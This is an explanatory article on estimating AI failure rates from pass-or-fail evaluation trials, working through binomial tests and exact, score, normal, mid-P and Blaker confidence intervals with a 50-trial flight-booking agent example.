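# Interval estimation of AI failure rates from pass-or-fail trials

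## Pass-or-fail trials and the binomial model

Interval estimation gives a range of values for an unknown quantity instead of a single number. Here the unknown quantity is how often an AI system fails, and the evidence is a limited number of runs, each marked pass or fail. Lu (2020), in *Estimating Instrument Performance*, set out the arithmetic for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) with instruments such as radiation detectors in mind, and the same formulas apply to language models.

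Suppose a tester gives an AI agent 50 flight-booking tasks, runs it once on each, and finds 2 failures. The agent failed on 4% of those runs, but someone who asks how often it fails usually wants to know about future runs.

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with set inputs and success criteria, and a trial as one attempt at a task. The judge is the person, program or model that marks a trial pass or fail, according to a rule for what counts as a failure. In an example from the guide, an agent can end a trial by saying that it has booked a flight, but the actual outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A judge that reads the closing message and a judge that queries the database could therefore report different failure counts for the same 50 trials. Suppose that the tester here checks the database.

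The observed rate is 2 divided by 50, or 4%. The failure rate is the unknown probability that a trial drawn from a stated population of tasks and runs ends in failure. A second batch of 50 trials would probably give a different observed rate, even if the failure rate had not changed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, measured this kind of variation across 60,000 agent runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of software-repair tasks. The runs used three models and two scaffolds, or harnesses (the software around a model that lets it act as an agent). A score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was picked. The standard deviation stayed above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words.

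Fifty trials is also a realistic number. Anthropic's guide recommends 20 to 50 tasks as a starting point for a team building its first evaluation. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) lists well-known benchmarks of about that size: 15 competition problems in AIME, 75 machine-learning contests in MLE Bench, and an average of 55 examples per task in LiveBench. Specialised tasks with reliable answers cost a lot to make, so evaluators tend to have few.

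### The binomial model

Estimating a failure rate from a count of failures requires a model of how such counts arise, usually the binomial. This model makes four assumptions. First, the tester fixes the number of trials in advance, for example at 50, rather than testing until something fails. Second, the trials are independent, so a failure on one does not change the chance of failure on the next. Third, every trial has the same probability of failure. Fourth, the judge's verdicts are correct; otherwise the count measures how often the judge gives a "fail" verdict rather than how often the AI fails.

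The binomial model assumes that every trial has the same probability of failure, yet tasks differ in difficulty. Anthropic's guide notes that an agent may succeed 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another. The assumption still holds if the tester draws each task at random from a very large pool and runs it once, because before the draw every trial's chance of failing is the average over the pool. The number of failures then follows the binomial model however uneven the tasks are. It would not if the tester ran ten tasks five times each, since repeated runs of a hard task tend to fail together. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) cites a case from repeated-run code evaluation in which the ordinary binomial interval was about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed set of problems and about half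 as wide as it should have been for new ones. The flight agent example therefore assumes that the 50 tasks are random draws from a large pool of bookings, with one run each.

Under these assumptions the probability of seeing exactly k failures is

Pr(k failures) = C(n, k) × θᵏ × (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where n is the number of trials, k is the number of failures, and θ (theta) is the failure rate, somewhere between 0 and 1. The term θᵏ is the chance that k particular trials all fail, and (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ is the chance that all the others pass. Multiplying these chances together is legitimate only because the trials are independent. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n trials are the failures. For 2 failures in 50 trials that is 50 × 49 / 2, or 1,225.

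Now suppose the true failure rate is 4%. The chance that one particular pair of trials fails and the other 48 pass is 0.04² × 0.96⁴⁸, about 0.000225. Multiply by the 1,225 possible pairs and the result is 0.276. The same sum for other rates and other counts gives this:

| True failure rate | 0 failures in 50 | 1 failure | 2 failures | 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60.5% | 30.6% | 7.6% | 1.4% |
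| 4% | 13.0% | 27.1% | 27.6% | 32.3% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 2.9% | 7.8% | 88.8% |

If an agent's true failure rate is 4%, the most likely count in 50 trials is 2 failures, but that exact count occurs in only about a quarter of evaluations. The same agent passes all 50 trials in 13% of evaluations, so a run without failures doesn't rule out a 4% rate. Agents with true rates of 1% and 10% produce exactly 2 failures almost equally often, and a 4% agent does so about three and a half times as often as either. Observing 2 failures is therefore weak evidence for 4% over those two rates, and it doesn't help distinguish 1% from 10%. It is evidence against higher rates, because at a true rate of 20% the chance of exactly 2 failures is only about 1 in 900.

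Lu shows how this overlap affects a purchasing decision. A buyer requires a detector that finds 95% of sources, tests a candidate 20 times, and rejects it only if it finds 16 or fewer. A detector that meets this requirement almost always passes. But one that finds 90% of sources also passes with probability 0.87, and one that finds only 80%, and so misses four times as many as the buyer allows, passes with probability 0.41.

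### Estimates, errors and tests

A point estimate is a single number given as the best guess at the unknown rate. For the flight agent, it is 4%. Lu justifies using the observed rate on the grounds that it is unbiased, meaning that its average over many batches of trials equals the true rate. But the tester has only one batch, and the rate observed in it may differ from the true rate.

The standard error estimates how much the observed rate would vary from batch to batch. Its formula is √(θ(1 − θ)/n), but the true rate θ is unknown, so analysts usually substitute the observed rate. With an observed rate of 4% in 50 trials, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points, and the conventional 95% error bar extends 1.96 standard errors each way, or 5.4 points. If the true rate were 10%, the actual standard error would be 4.2 points, and if it were 1%, only 1.4. Chance variation in the observed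 rate therefore also changes the width of the error bar. Lu adds that a standard error alone does not justify a probability statement about where the true rate lies, which also requires knowing the shape of the distribution of observed rates.

In a hypothesis test, the tester assumes that a candidate failure rate is the true one and calculates how surprising the observed count would then be. The measure of surprise is the p-value, which is the probability, under that rate and the rest of the model, of a count at least as extreme as the one observed. A candidate rate of 10% would give 5 failures on average, so the observed 2 is low, and the p-value is the chance of 2 or fewer. Adding the first three entries in the table's bottom row gives about 11%. A tester who rejects candidates only when the p-value is below 5% would keep this one. The same tester would reject 20%, for which the chance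 of 2 or fewer failures is 0.13%. A rate of 1% would give half a failure on average, so the p-value is the chance of 2 or more, which is about 9%, and the tester would keep 1% too.

*The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) gives the American Statistical Association's position that a p-value describes the data in relation to a hypothesis, and does not give the probability that the hypothesis is true. The 11% above is therefore not the probability that the agent's failure rate is 10%. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) adds that a p-value tests every assumption behind the calculation at once, so a tiny one indicates that at least one assumption is wrong, but not which one. The 0.13% above could mean that the failure rate is not 20%. It could also mean that the 50 tasks were near-copies of one easy booking,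 in which case an agent that fails on 20% of all bookings might well show 2 failures or none.

An interval procedure is a rule that turns any count into a range of rates. Its coverage is the probability, over repeated evaluations, that the range contains the true failure rate. The confidence level, typically 95%, is the coverage the procedure is supposed to have. If a thousand testers each ran the flight agent on a fresh draw of 50 tasks, they would get different counts and so report different ranges. If the procedure has its stated 95% coverage, about 950 of those ranges would contain the agent's true rate. The tester who saw 2 failures cannot know whether her range is one of them. Greenland and colleagues note that Jerzy Neyman, the statistician who proposed confidence intervals in this form, insisted that coverage applies to a long sequence of intervals, not to any single one.

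A procedure's actual coverage can fall short of the level on its label. Nobody can check this in a real evaluation, where the true rate is unknown, but it is easy to check in a simulation. Bowyer and colleagues did so by choosing the true rates themselves, generating 80,000 artificial evaluations of 3 to 100 trials per experiment, and counting how often each kind of interval contained the rate they had put in. Any claim that one sort of interval is more reliable than another comes down to a count of this kind, or to the equivalent calculation from the binomial formula, together with the width of the intervals. (Width has to come into it because a range from 0% to 100% has perfect coverage.)

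### What a failure rate belongs to

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a model's failure rate is not a fixed property, although people talk about it as one. The rate an evaluator observes depends on the model, the procedure for eliciting failures, the scoring rule, the threat model (the type of misuse or harm being tested) and how trials are sampled. A change in any of the last four can change the rate even when the model stays the same. For instance, a stricter judge produces a higher failure rate.

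Anthropic uses "evaluating an agent" to mean evaluating the model and its harness together. Its *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that infrastructure configuration can also shift scores on agentic coding benchmarks by several percentage points, sometimes by more than the gap between neighbours on a leaderboard. If a tester measures a failure rate of 4% one month and 8% the next, a change of servers could therefore explain the difference.

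Evaluators also need to state which population of tasks a failure rate covers. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates failure rates from repeated responses with the model, prompt and temperature held fixed. This gives a rate for one prompt, which may be what an evaluator wants, but it doesn't establish the rate for other prompts. For benchmarks, NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on the particular questions in the test from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. It recommends that evaluators specify which they mean, because uncertainty is calculated differently for each.

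A full description of the flight agent's failure rate would specify the model, the harness, the servers and settings, the pool of bookings attempted, and how failure is judged (by the state of the database). Reports often shorten this to "a 4% failure rate". An interval can't make up for the missing details, because the binomial calculation accounts only for chance variation between samples. A very narrow interval can therefore surround the rate for the wrong set of tasks.

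Even with all of that settled, 2 failures in 50 trials are reasonably consistent with a failure rate of 1% or 10%, but not 20%. A report could give the range of rates that a test does not reject, or it could give the observed rate of 4% with an error bar of 5.4 points. Both are confidence intervals, but they come from different tests, and only the second presents a single estimate first.

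## Building an interval by rejecting implausible rates

To build an interval, the tester uses the same test to compare every failure rate from 0% to 100% with the observed count, and keeps the rates that the test does not reject. Statisticians call this inverting a test. Schilling and Doi, in *A Coverage Probability Approach to Finding an Optimal Binomial Confidence Procedure*, note that most procedures for binomial intervals rely on this link between tests and intervals. The procedures differ mainly in which test they invert. The version below uses exact binomial probabilities.

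### Testing candidate rates against 2 failures in 50

The flight agent failed 2 of its 50 trials. Before she tests any candidate failure rate, the tester decides how improbable a count must be for her to reject the rate. For a 95% interval, she allows 5% in total, with 2.5% for counts that are too low for the candidate rate and 2.5% for counts that are too high. For each candidate, she then calculates the probability of 2 or fewer failures and the probability of 2 or more, and rejects the candidate if either is 2.5% or less.

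Take a candidate rate of 15%. An agent that fails that often would average 7.5 failures in 50 trials, so 2 looks low. The binomial formula gives 0.03% for no failures, 0.26% for one and 1.13% for two, which add up to about 1.4%. She rejects 15%. At a candidate rate of 0.4% the count looks high instead. Such an agent would pass all 50 trials 81.8% of the time and fail exactly one 16.4% of the time, which leaves about 1.7% for 2 or more failures, so she rejects 0.4% as well. Here are those two rates with some others:

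| Candidate rate | Chance of 2 or fewer failures | Chance of 2 or more failures | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 99.9% | 1.7% | reject |
| 0.5% | 99.8% | 2.6% | keep |
| 1% | 98.6% | 8.9% | keep |
| 4% | 67.7% | 60.0% | keep |
| 10% | 11.2% | 96.6% | keep |
| 13% | 3.4% | 99.2% | keep |
| 14% | 2.2% | 99.5% | reject |
| 15% | 1.4% | 99.7% | reject |

The upper boundary lies somewhere between 13% and 14%, and trying finer steps puts it at 13.7%. The lower boundary is just under 0.5%. The acceptance interval for 2 failures in 50 is therefore about 0.5% to 13.7%. (Keeping a rate means only that this test failed to rule it out.)

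The tester can reject whole ranges of failure rates without testing each rate. Imagine that each trial comes with a random number between 0 and 1, and that the trial fails if its number is below the failure rate. Raising the rate can turn passes into failures, but never failures into passes. So the chance of 2 or fewer failures falls as the rate rises, which Scholz (2007) proves with calculus in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial*. Once the tester has rejected 14% because 2 or fewer failures would be too unlikely at that rate, she can also reject every higher rate. Similarly, once she has rejected 0.4% because 2 or more failures would be too unlikely, she can reject every lower rate. The remaining rates therefore form one unbroken range.

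The tester can't end up rejecting every rate with these tests. If the two boundaries crossed, some candidate rate would fail both tests, so its chance of 2 or fewer failures and its chance of 2 or more would add up to at most 5%. But those two chances cover every possible count, and include a count of exactly 2 twice, so they always add up to more than 100%. Scholz uses this contradiction to show that the lower limit is always below the upper one.

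### Regions of counts and intervals of rates

The tester can also fix a candidate rate and ask which failure counts would have led her to keep it. These counts form the candidate's acceptance region. For a rate of 10%, the region runs from 1 to 9 failures. She would have rejected that rate after seeing 0 failures, which has a 0.5% chance, or 10 or more, which has a chance of just under 2.5%, because both results are too unlikely at that rate.

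| Candidate rate | Acceptance region, in failures out of 50 | Chance of a count outside it, if the rate is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0 to 1 | 1.7% |
| 1% | 0 to 2 | 1.4% |
| 4% | 0 to 5 | 1.4% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 3.0% |
| 15% | 3 to 13 | 2.7% |

Each failure rate has an acceptance region, a set of counts that the tester could write down before the agent had run a single trial. Once she has observed a count, the acceptance interval is the set of rates whose regions contain it. For an observed count of 2, the interval includes 1%, 4% and 10%, because their regions contain 2, and excludes 0.4% and 15%, because theirs do not.

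Neyman (1937) explained the construction with a diagram in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation*, and introduced the term "region of acceptance" for this purpose. His diagram has three axes because his example has two observed quantities, but a single count needs only two axes. The possible counts, 0 to 50, go along the bottom and the candidate rates go up the side. At the height of each rate, a horizontal bar covers the counts in its acceptance region. At 10% the bar runs from 1 to 9, and at 15% from 3 to 13. Together, the bars form a band that rises from the bottom left corner to the top right. The tester draws this band without using any data. Once she has seen 2 failures, she draws a vertical line up from 2 on the bottom axis. The line enters the band at 0.5% and leaves it at 13.7%.

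In quality control, an "acceptance interval" is an interval of permissible measured values, as defined in *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML). For example, if a grocery scale has to show between 999.5 and 1,000.5 grams for a one-kilogram weight, an inspector might allow for measurement error by passing only scales whose readings fall within slightly narrower limits. Those narrower limits are the acceptance interval. Pál and Makai (2002), in *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems*, use the term similarly for the calculated outputs of a model of, for instance, a nuclear power plant. These limits are set in advance and apply to what is observed, so they are more like an acceptance region than the range of failure rates that we call an acceptance interval here.

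### Why the interval covers the true rate

Suppose the flight agent's true failure rate is 10%, although the tester doesn't know it. Her interval leaves out 10% only if her test of 10% rejects it. The test rejects 10% when she sees no failures or at least 10, which happens in 3.0% of evaluations. In the other 97.0%, her interval contains the true rate.

The general proof is no longer than that. Write θ for the true failure rate and α for the total allowance, here 5%. Then

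Pr(interval omits θ) = Pr(count falls outside θ's acceptance region) ≤ α/2 + α/2 = α

The equality holds because the interval leaves out θ exactly when the tester rejects it. The inequality holds because the tester built each rate's region so that, if that rate is true, the count has at most an α/2 chance of falling below the region and at most an α/2 chance of falling above it. Coverage is therefore at least 1 − α, or 95%. The argument works for any θ, so the tester doesn't need to know the true rate or how probable each rate was beforehand.

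The proof does need the binomial model to hold. With ten tasks run five times each, for example, the inequality could fail.

Neyman's guarantee holds across different evaluations as well as repeats of the same one. He imagines a statistician who works through a thousand different estimation problems, each with its own unknown quantity. About the stated share of the resulting intervals will be correct. A laboratory that tests a booking agent on 50 tasks this week and a coding agent on 200 the next can therefore count both intervals towards the same long run.

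Lu uses the equivalence in the other direction, to get a test from an interval. If a contract later mentions a failure rate of 15%, the tester can test that rate without a new calculation. Her interval excludes 15%, so the test rejects it. If 15% were the true rate, the test would have at most a 5% chance of rejecting it.

This method also allows intervals other than 0.5% to 13.7%. Any acceptance regions work, provided that each holds at least 95% of the probability under its own rate and that together they leave one unbroken range of rates for every count. If the tester had allowed 1% for counts that are too low and 4% for counts that are too high, her interval would have been about 0.6% to 15.8%, with the same guarantee. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Neyman method of confidence intervals* notes that the method in general yields a system of intervals, which leaves the problem of choosing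 the best one.

Neyman considered an interval best if it contained wrong values as seldom as possible while containing the true one with the stated frequency. He proved that for most of the smooth probability laws used in practice, no method achieves this against every wrong value at once. Making a procedure better at excluding rates that are too high makes it worse at excluding rates that are too low. The even split is a sensible convention for someone who cares about both kinds of error, but no theorem requires it.

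### The exact interval and its formula

The interval with an even split is the Clopper–Pearson interval, or exact interval, which C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson introduced in a 1934 paper. They begin by saying that a single estimate is of little use without some measure of its reliability. The usual measure was the probable error, about two-thirds of a standard error. Analysts would take the range within three probable errors of the estimate and conclude that the true value very probably lay inside it. Clopper and Pearson object that it was hard to define that probability precisely, or to say how far wrong the probable error itself might be, since it too came from the sample.

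Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, proposed fixing in advance a rule that gives two limits for any number of trials and any count. Confidence in the rule would depend on how often its predictions proved right "in the long run of statistical experience". They applied the idea to a random sample from a very large population, some of whose members have a certain characteristic. This is the flight agent's situation if the characteristic is a failed booking. Clopper and Pearson supplied charts so that readers could find the limits without computers, and the charts also helped with planning sample size.

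They credited the underlying idea to the statistician R. A. Fisher, who called it "fiducial". Their title includes "confidence or fiducial" because the two approaches were hard to tell apart in 1934. Zabell (1992), in *R. A. Fisher and the Fiducial Argument*, calls Fisher's original 1930 version virtually indistinguishable from Neyman's, although Fisher wanted to restrict its use. Neyman presented his own account in an appendix to another 1934 paper, according to Utah State University's *Confidence Intervals*. His 1937 paper, with the diagram, gave the general theory.

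For k failures in n trials, the lower limit L and the upper limit U are the rates at which the two tail probabilities exactly use up their allowances:

Pr(k or more failures, if the rate is L) = Σ C(n, i) × Lⁱ × (1 − L)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α/2, summing over i from k to n

Pr(k or fewer failures, if the rate is U) = Σ C(n, i) × Uⁱ × (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α/2, summing over i from 0 to k

If there are no failures the first equation has no solution and L is 0. If every trial fails, U is 1.

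Solving these by trial and error is what the first table did. Software gets the answer in one step from the beta distribution, a family of probability distributions on the numbers between 0 and 1, and the random numbers from earlier show why. Give each of the 50 trials its number again, and let a trial fail if its number is below the failure rate. There are 2 or more failures exactly when the second-smallest of the 50 numbers is below the rate. The second-smallest of 50 such numbers follows a beta distribution with parameters 2 and 49. So the rate at which 2 or more failures has a 2.5% chance is the point that this distribution falls below 2.5% of the time. In general:

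L = the α/2 quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1)

U = the 1 − α/2 quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k)

A quantile is the value below which a given share of the distribution lies. For the flight agent, L is the 2.5% quantile of Beta(2, 49), which is 0.0049, and U is the 97.5% quantile of Beta(3, 48), which is 0.137. Scholz gives the commands for calculating these quantiles, BETAINV in Excel and qbeta in R. The beta distribution is only a tool for calculating L and U here, and it does not describe how probable the different failure rates are.

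### Why real coverage is higher than 95%

In Neyman's general theory, each acceptance region has exactly the stated probability. This is usually impossible with whole-number counts. In the test of 10%, the tester can reject low counts with a total probability of up to 2.5%. Zero failures has a probability of 0.5%, but including 1 failure would bring the total to 3.4%. She therefore rejects only zero, which leaves two percentage points unused. At the high end, counts of 10 or more have a total probability of almost exactly 2.5%, so she rejects those. In total, the test wrongly rejects a true rate of 10% in 3.0% of evaluations instead of 5%, so coverage is 97.0%.

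Coverage also jumps as the true rate changes. If the true rate is just under 13.7%, the tester who sees 2 failures keeps it in her interval, and coverage is 97.9%. If it is just over 13.7%, she rejects it after seeing 2 failures, and coverage drops to 96.0%. Coverage jumps like this at every possible end point of an interval, as Scholz's plots for 11 and for 100 trials show. It generally doesn't fall all the way to 95%, because the two tails rarely use their full allowances at the same true rate.

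The surplus coverage is largest at low failure rates, which evaluators of a fairly reliable system are most likely to encounter. With 50 trials, any true rate below about 7.1% has more than a 2.5% chance of producing no failures. No count is then low enough to rule out that rate, so the 2.5% allowance for low counts goes unused, and the nominal 95% interval has coverage of at least 97.5%.

The name "exact" is therefore slightly misleading. The probabilities in the calculation are exact, and the guarantee of at least 95% is strict, but the coverage is hardly ever exactly 95%. The strict guarantee also makes the interval wider, since it could exclude a few more rates and still contain the true one in about 95% of evaluations on average. The score interval and similar methods aim for that average, at the risk of falling below 95% for some true rates.

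Statisticians disagree about whether the guarantee justifies the wider interval. *Sample Size Calculations for Binomial Distributions* (2025), an engineer's derivation of the formula, cites Brown, Cai and DasGupta's 2001 judgement that the interval is "wastefully conservative". It uses the interval anyway, because the interval leads to too many trials rather than too few, which is the safer mistake in a regulated industry. Scholz also favours the interval. He often deals with accidents and defects, and treats any extra coverage as a bonus. Thulin's *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) reports that some regulators require exact intervals, and argues that exact calculation is especially worthwhile for counts, because the binomial model is often literally true, whereas a normal curve is nearly always an approximation to real measurements. This last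 argument applies to AI evaluations only as far as the sampling fits the binomial model.

### One-sided and two-sided intervals

Someone deciding whether to deploy the flight agent may care only about how high its failure rate could be. The interval from 0.5% to 13.7% uses half of its error allowance to set the lower limit, which doesn't help with that decision.

A one-sided interval uses the whole 5% to reject rates that are too high. The tester now rejects a candidate rate only if it gives 2 or fewer failures a probability of 5% or less, and never rejects one for being too low. The surviving rates run from 0% to an upper bound of 12.1%. This bound solves the same tail equation as U, with α in place of α/2, so in R it is qbeta(0.95, 3, 48). The proof of coverage is the same, with one tail instead of two. The top of a two-sided 95% interval is therefore a one-sided 97.5% bound, and the top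 of a two-sided 90% interval is a one-sided 95% bound.

Neyman treated one-sided estimation as a separate problem, with examples such as a buyer who wants an upper limit on the percentage of defective items in a batch. He found that a best solution exists more often when only errors in one direction matter, because there is no longer a trade-off between excluding high rates and excluding low ones. Gilliam, Leigh and colleagues (2009) make a similar point about contraband detectors in *Pass-Fail Testing*, where the one-sided binomial test is the most powerful test at its level.

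Gilliam and colleagues also show how much the bound depends on the confidence level. If a detector gets 29 of 30 trials right, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it is right more than 85% of the time, with 81% confidence that it is right more than 90% of the time, or with 44% confidence that it is right more than 95% of the time. All three statements come from the same result, so a bound is close to meaningless without its confidence level.

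The same arithmetic gives the maximum number of failures that a requirement allows. If a buyer requires an upper bound of no more than 10%, the flight agent can fail at most 1 of 50 trials at 95% confidence. At 68% confidence, the level Gilliam and colleagues use for their table, it can fail up to 3.

For rare failures, Scholz recommends the one-sided upper bound over the top of a two-sided interval. He calculates that, if no trial fails, a tester using the two-sided interval would need about 23% more trials to reach the same upper limit at 95% confidence.

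One-sided bounds have uneven coverage too. Scholz simulated 1,000 batches of 100 trials at each of several true rates and computed the 95% upper bound for every batch. The smallest bound that 100 trials can produce is 2.95%, so at a true rate of 2.9% no bound could be too low, and coverage was 100%. The share of bounds that were too low was 3.8% at a true rate of 3.0%, 1.7% at 4.0%, and 0.9% at 4.3%. Raising the true rate from 2.9% to 3.0% thus took this share from zero to nearly the 5% that a 95% bound allows. Unlike the two-sided interval, the one-sided bound has exactly 95% coverage at some true rates, so it can't be tightened in general without breaking the guarantee.

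The tester has to choose between a one-sided and a two-sided interval before she sees the count. StatPages' *Exact Binomial and Poisson Confidence Intervals*, an online calculator, for some years made an exception for certain observed values. Its author removed the exception in 2007 because it pushed coverage below 95% for some true rates. The same can happen with the flight agent if the tester waits for the count, notices which side of a candidate rate it falls on, and then allows the full 5% on that side. If the true rate is 10%, she rejects it after 0 or 1 failures, or after 10 or more. Those counts have a combined probability of 5.8%, so her "95%" interval has coverage of 94.2%.

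## How the interval compares with an estimate plus or minus an error

For 2 failures in 50 trials, the exact interval runs from 0.5% to 13.7%, and the conventional error bar runs from −1.4% to 9.4%. Both are labeled 95%, and much of the difference between them comes from which failure rate the tester puts into the standard error formula.

### Two ways to calculate the standard error

The error bar relies on a normal approximation. When n is large, the observed rate p̂ = k/n follows roughly a bell curve centred on the true rate θ, so it falls within 1.96 standard errors of θ about 95% of the time. The tester can therefore keep a candidate rate θ whenever

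|p̂ − θ| ≤ 1.96 × standard error

and reject it otherwise. But the standard error, √(θ(1 − θ)/n), itself depends on the failure rate. Thulin's *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* derives two well-known intervals from this one inequality, which part ways over what to do about that.

The normal error bar uses the observed rate in place of θ. The standard error is then the same number for every candidate, and the candidates that survive are

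p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

Statisticians call this the Wald interval.

The score interval, which Edwin Wilson published in 1927, uses the candidate's own rate. When the tester considers 10%, she asks how much observed rates would vary if 10% were true, and she recalculates for every other candidate. Squaring the inequality, with z for 1.96, gives

(p̂ − θ)² ≤ z² × θ(1 − θ)/n

which rearranges into a quadratic in θ:

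(n + z²)θ² − (2k + z²)θ + k²/n ≤ 0

For 2 failures in 50 this is 53.84θ² − 7.84θ + 0.08 ≤ 0, and it holds between 1.1% and 13.5%. In general the limits are

(k + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z/(n + z²) × √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)

The midpoint of the score interval is the failure rate the tester would have observed with about 1.9 more failures and 1.9 more passes. Here the midpoint is 7.3%, so the interval isn't centred on the observed 4%.

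The normal and score tests can disagree about the same candidate rate. A rate of 10% is 6 points above the observed 4%. The normal test rejects it because the standard error calculated at 4% is 2.8 points, which makes the gap 2.2 standard errors. But if the agent did fail 10% of the time, observed rates would have a standard error of 4.2 points. The score test uses that figure, so the gap is only 1.4 standard errors and the test keeps 10%. The exact test also keeps it.

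The score test is inaccurate at the low end. For a candidate rate of 1%, the standard error is 1.4 points, so the observed 4% lies 2.1 standard errors above it, and the tester rejects it. Yet an agent that fails 1% of the time has an 8.9% chance of producing 2 or more failures in 50 trials. The score interval corrects the standard error but still relies on a symmetrical bell curve, while the real distribution of counts at a 1% rate peaks at zero and trails off to the right.

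| Procedure | 2 failures in 50 | No failures in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal error bar | −1.4% to 9.4% | 0% to 0% |
| Score interval | 1.1% to 13.5% | 0% to 7.1% |
| Exact interval | 0.5% to 13.7% | 0% to 7.1% |

The negative lower limit is mostly a cosmetic problem, since the tester can cut the bar off at zero. According to Bowyer and colleagues, the lower limit is negative whenever the observed failure rate is below 1/(1 + n/z²). With 50 trials that threshold is 7.1%, so 1, 2 or 3 failures produce a negative limit.

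An estimate plus or minus its standard error does much worse than the interval after a run without failures. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the procedure rejects every failure rate except 0%, including rates at which a clean run is the most likely result. A common fix, the continuity correction, widens the bar by 1/(2n) at each end, where n is the number of trials, as Lu describes. With 50 trials, this changes the bar from "0% to 0%" to "−1% to 1%". The correction doesn't help much, because the bar still excludes a failure rate of 4%, at which an agent has a 13% chance of a clean run.

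### Counting the misses at a true rate of 2%

Suppose the flight agent's true failure rate is 2%. With 50 trials, only a few failure counts are likely, and the tester can check by hand which of them give an interval that contains 2%.

| Failures in 50 | Probability at a 2% rate | Normal bar contains 2%? | Score interval? | Exact interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.4% | no | yes | yes |
| 1 | 37.2% | yes | yes | yes |
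| 2 | 18.6% | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | 6.1% | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | 1.5% | yes | no | no |
| 5 | 0.3% | yes | no | no |
| 6 or more | under 0.1% | no | no | no |

Adding up the "yes" rows gives coverage of about 64% for the normal bar, 92% for the score interval and 98% for the exact one. These figures are calculated from the binomial formula, so they have no simulation error, but they do depend on the model holding.

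The normal bar's column is also an acceptance region, because the bar also comes from inverting a test. The region is strange because it includes 5 failures but excludes none. If the true failure rate is 2%, 5 failures happen in one of 370 evaluations, while no failures happen in more than a third of them. The test behaves this way because it measures the distance from 2% in standard errors estimated from the observed failures, and that standard error shrinks as the count falls.

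Nearly all of the normal bar's misses come from runs with no failures, where it puts the failure rate at exactly zero. The score interval misses when an unlucky batch of 3 or more failures pushes its whole range above 2%. So at low failure rates the normal bar tends to make an agent look safer than it is, while the score interval tends to make it look worse. A coverage figure counts these mistakes equally, although they are very different for a decision about deployment.

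The same counting at other rates gives this:

| True failure rate | Normal error bar | Score interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35% | 16% | 84% | 99% |
| 1% | 39% | 91% | 99% |
| 2% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| 4% | 87% | 95% | 99% |
| 10% | 88% | 97% | 97% |
| 20% | 94% | 95% | 97% |

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that the normal bar's coverage is erratic even at sample sizes well beyond those where people had learned to distrust it, and called the usual textbook safety rules "misleading and defective". One such rule requires at least five expected failures and five expected passes. A 10% failure rate with 50 trials satisfies it, but the bar's coverage is 88%.

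Running more trials can even reduce coverage. With a true rate of 2%, the normal bar has coverage of about 94% at 145 trials but 80% at 150. Coverage drops because, with the larger number of trials, the upper end of the bar for a single failure falls just below 2%, so the bar misses the true rate in the 15% of evaluations that have exactly one failure. A tester who added five trials for safety would lose 14 points of coverage, and nothing in her data would show it. *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions* (2002), by the same three statisticians, reported that the bar was still in near universal use.

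### Intervals between the score and the exact

The exact interval has the opposite fault, in that it keeps more candidates than a 95% label requires. Several procedures try to trim it.

The mid-P interval counts only half the probability of the observed result. Suppose a tester sees 2 failures in 50 trials. To test whether a candidate rate is too high, the exact method adds the probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 failures, while the mid-P method includes only half the probability of 2. At a candidate rate of 13%, this lowers the sum from 3.4% to 2.1%, which is enough to reject that rate. Because failures come in whole numbers, the exact tail probabilities are too large on average, and halving the last term compensates. The resulting mid-P interval is about 0.7% to 12.6%. However, the mid-P method does not guarantee the stated coverage. At a true rate of 5.85%, for example, coverage drops to about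 92.5%.

Blaker's interval, from 2000, keeps the 95% guarantee but uses more of the 5% allowance for error. The exact test reserves 2.5% for low counts, which goes unused when the failure rate is small, and Blaker's method makes it available for high counts. For each candidate failure rate, the method takes the smaller tail probability at the observed count, adds the largest opposite tail that is no bigger, and rejects the candidate if the total is 5% or less. Suppose an agent fails 2 of 50 trials. At a candidate rate of 0.6%, the chance of 2 or more failures is 3.6%. The low end adds nothing, because even the lowest count, zero failures, has a 74% chance. The total stays at 3.6%, so the method rejects 0.6%, which the exact test would keep. At 13.6%, the chance of 2 or fewer failures is 2.6% and the opposite tail (13 or more) adds 1.4%, so the method rejects this rate too, with a total of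 about 4%. The resulting interval is about 0.7% to 13.4%.

Blaker's interval is always inside the exact one and never has less than 95% coverage, but Thulin still prefers the exact interval. The set of failure rates that Blaker's test does not reject is sometimes two separate ranges with a gap between them, and its upper limit can stay the same when the tester changes the confidence level. The Blyth–Still–Casella interval is the shortest possible with guaranteed coverage, but its 90% interval can extend beyond its 95% one. A tester who has to explain her results to others might reasonably accept a slightly wider interval to avoid these complications.

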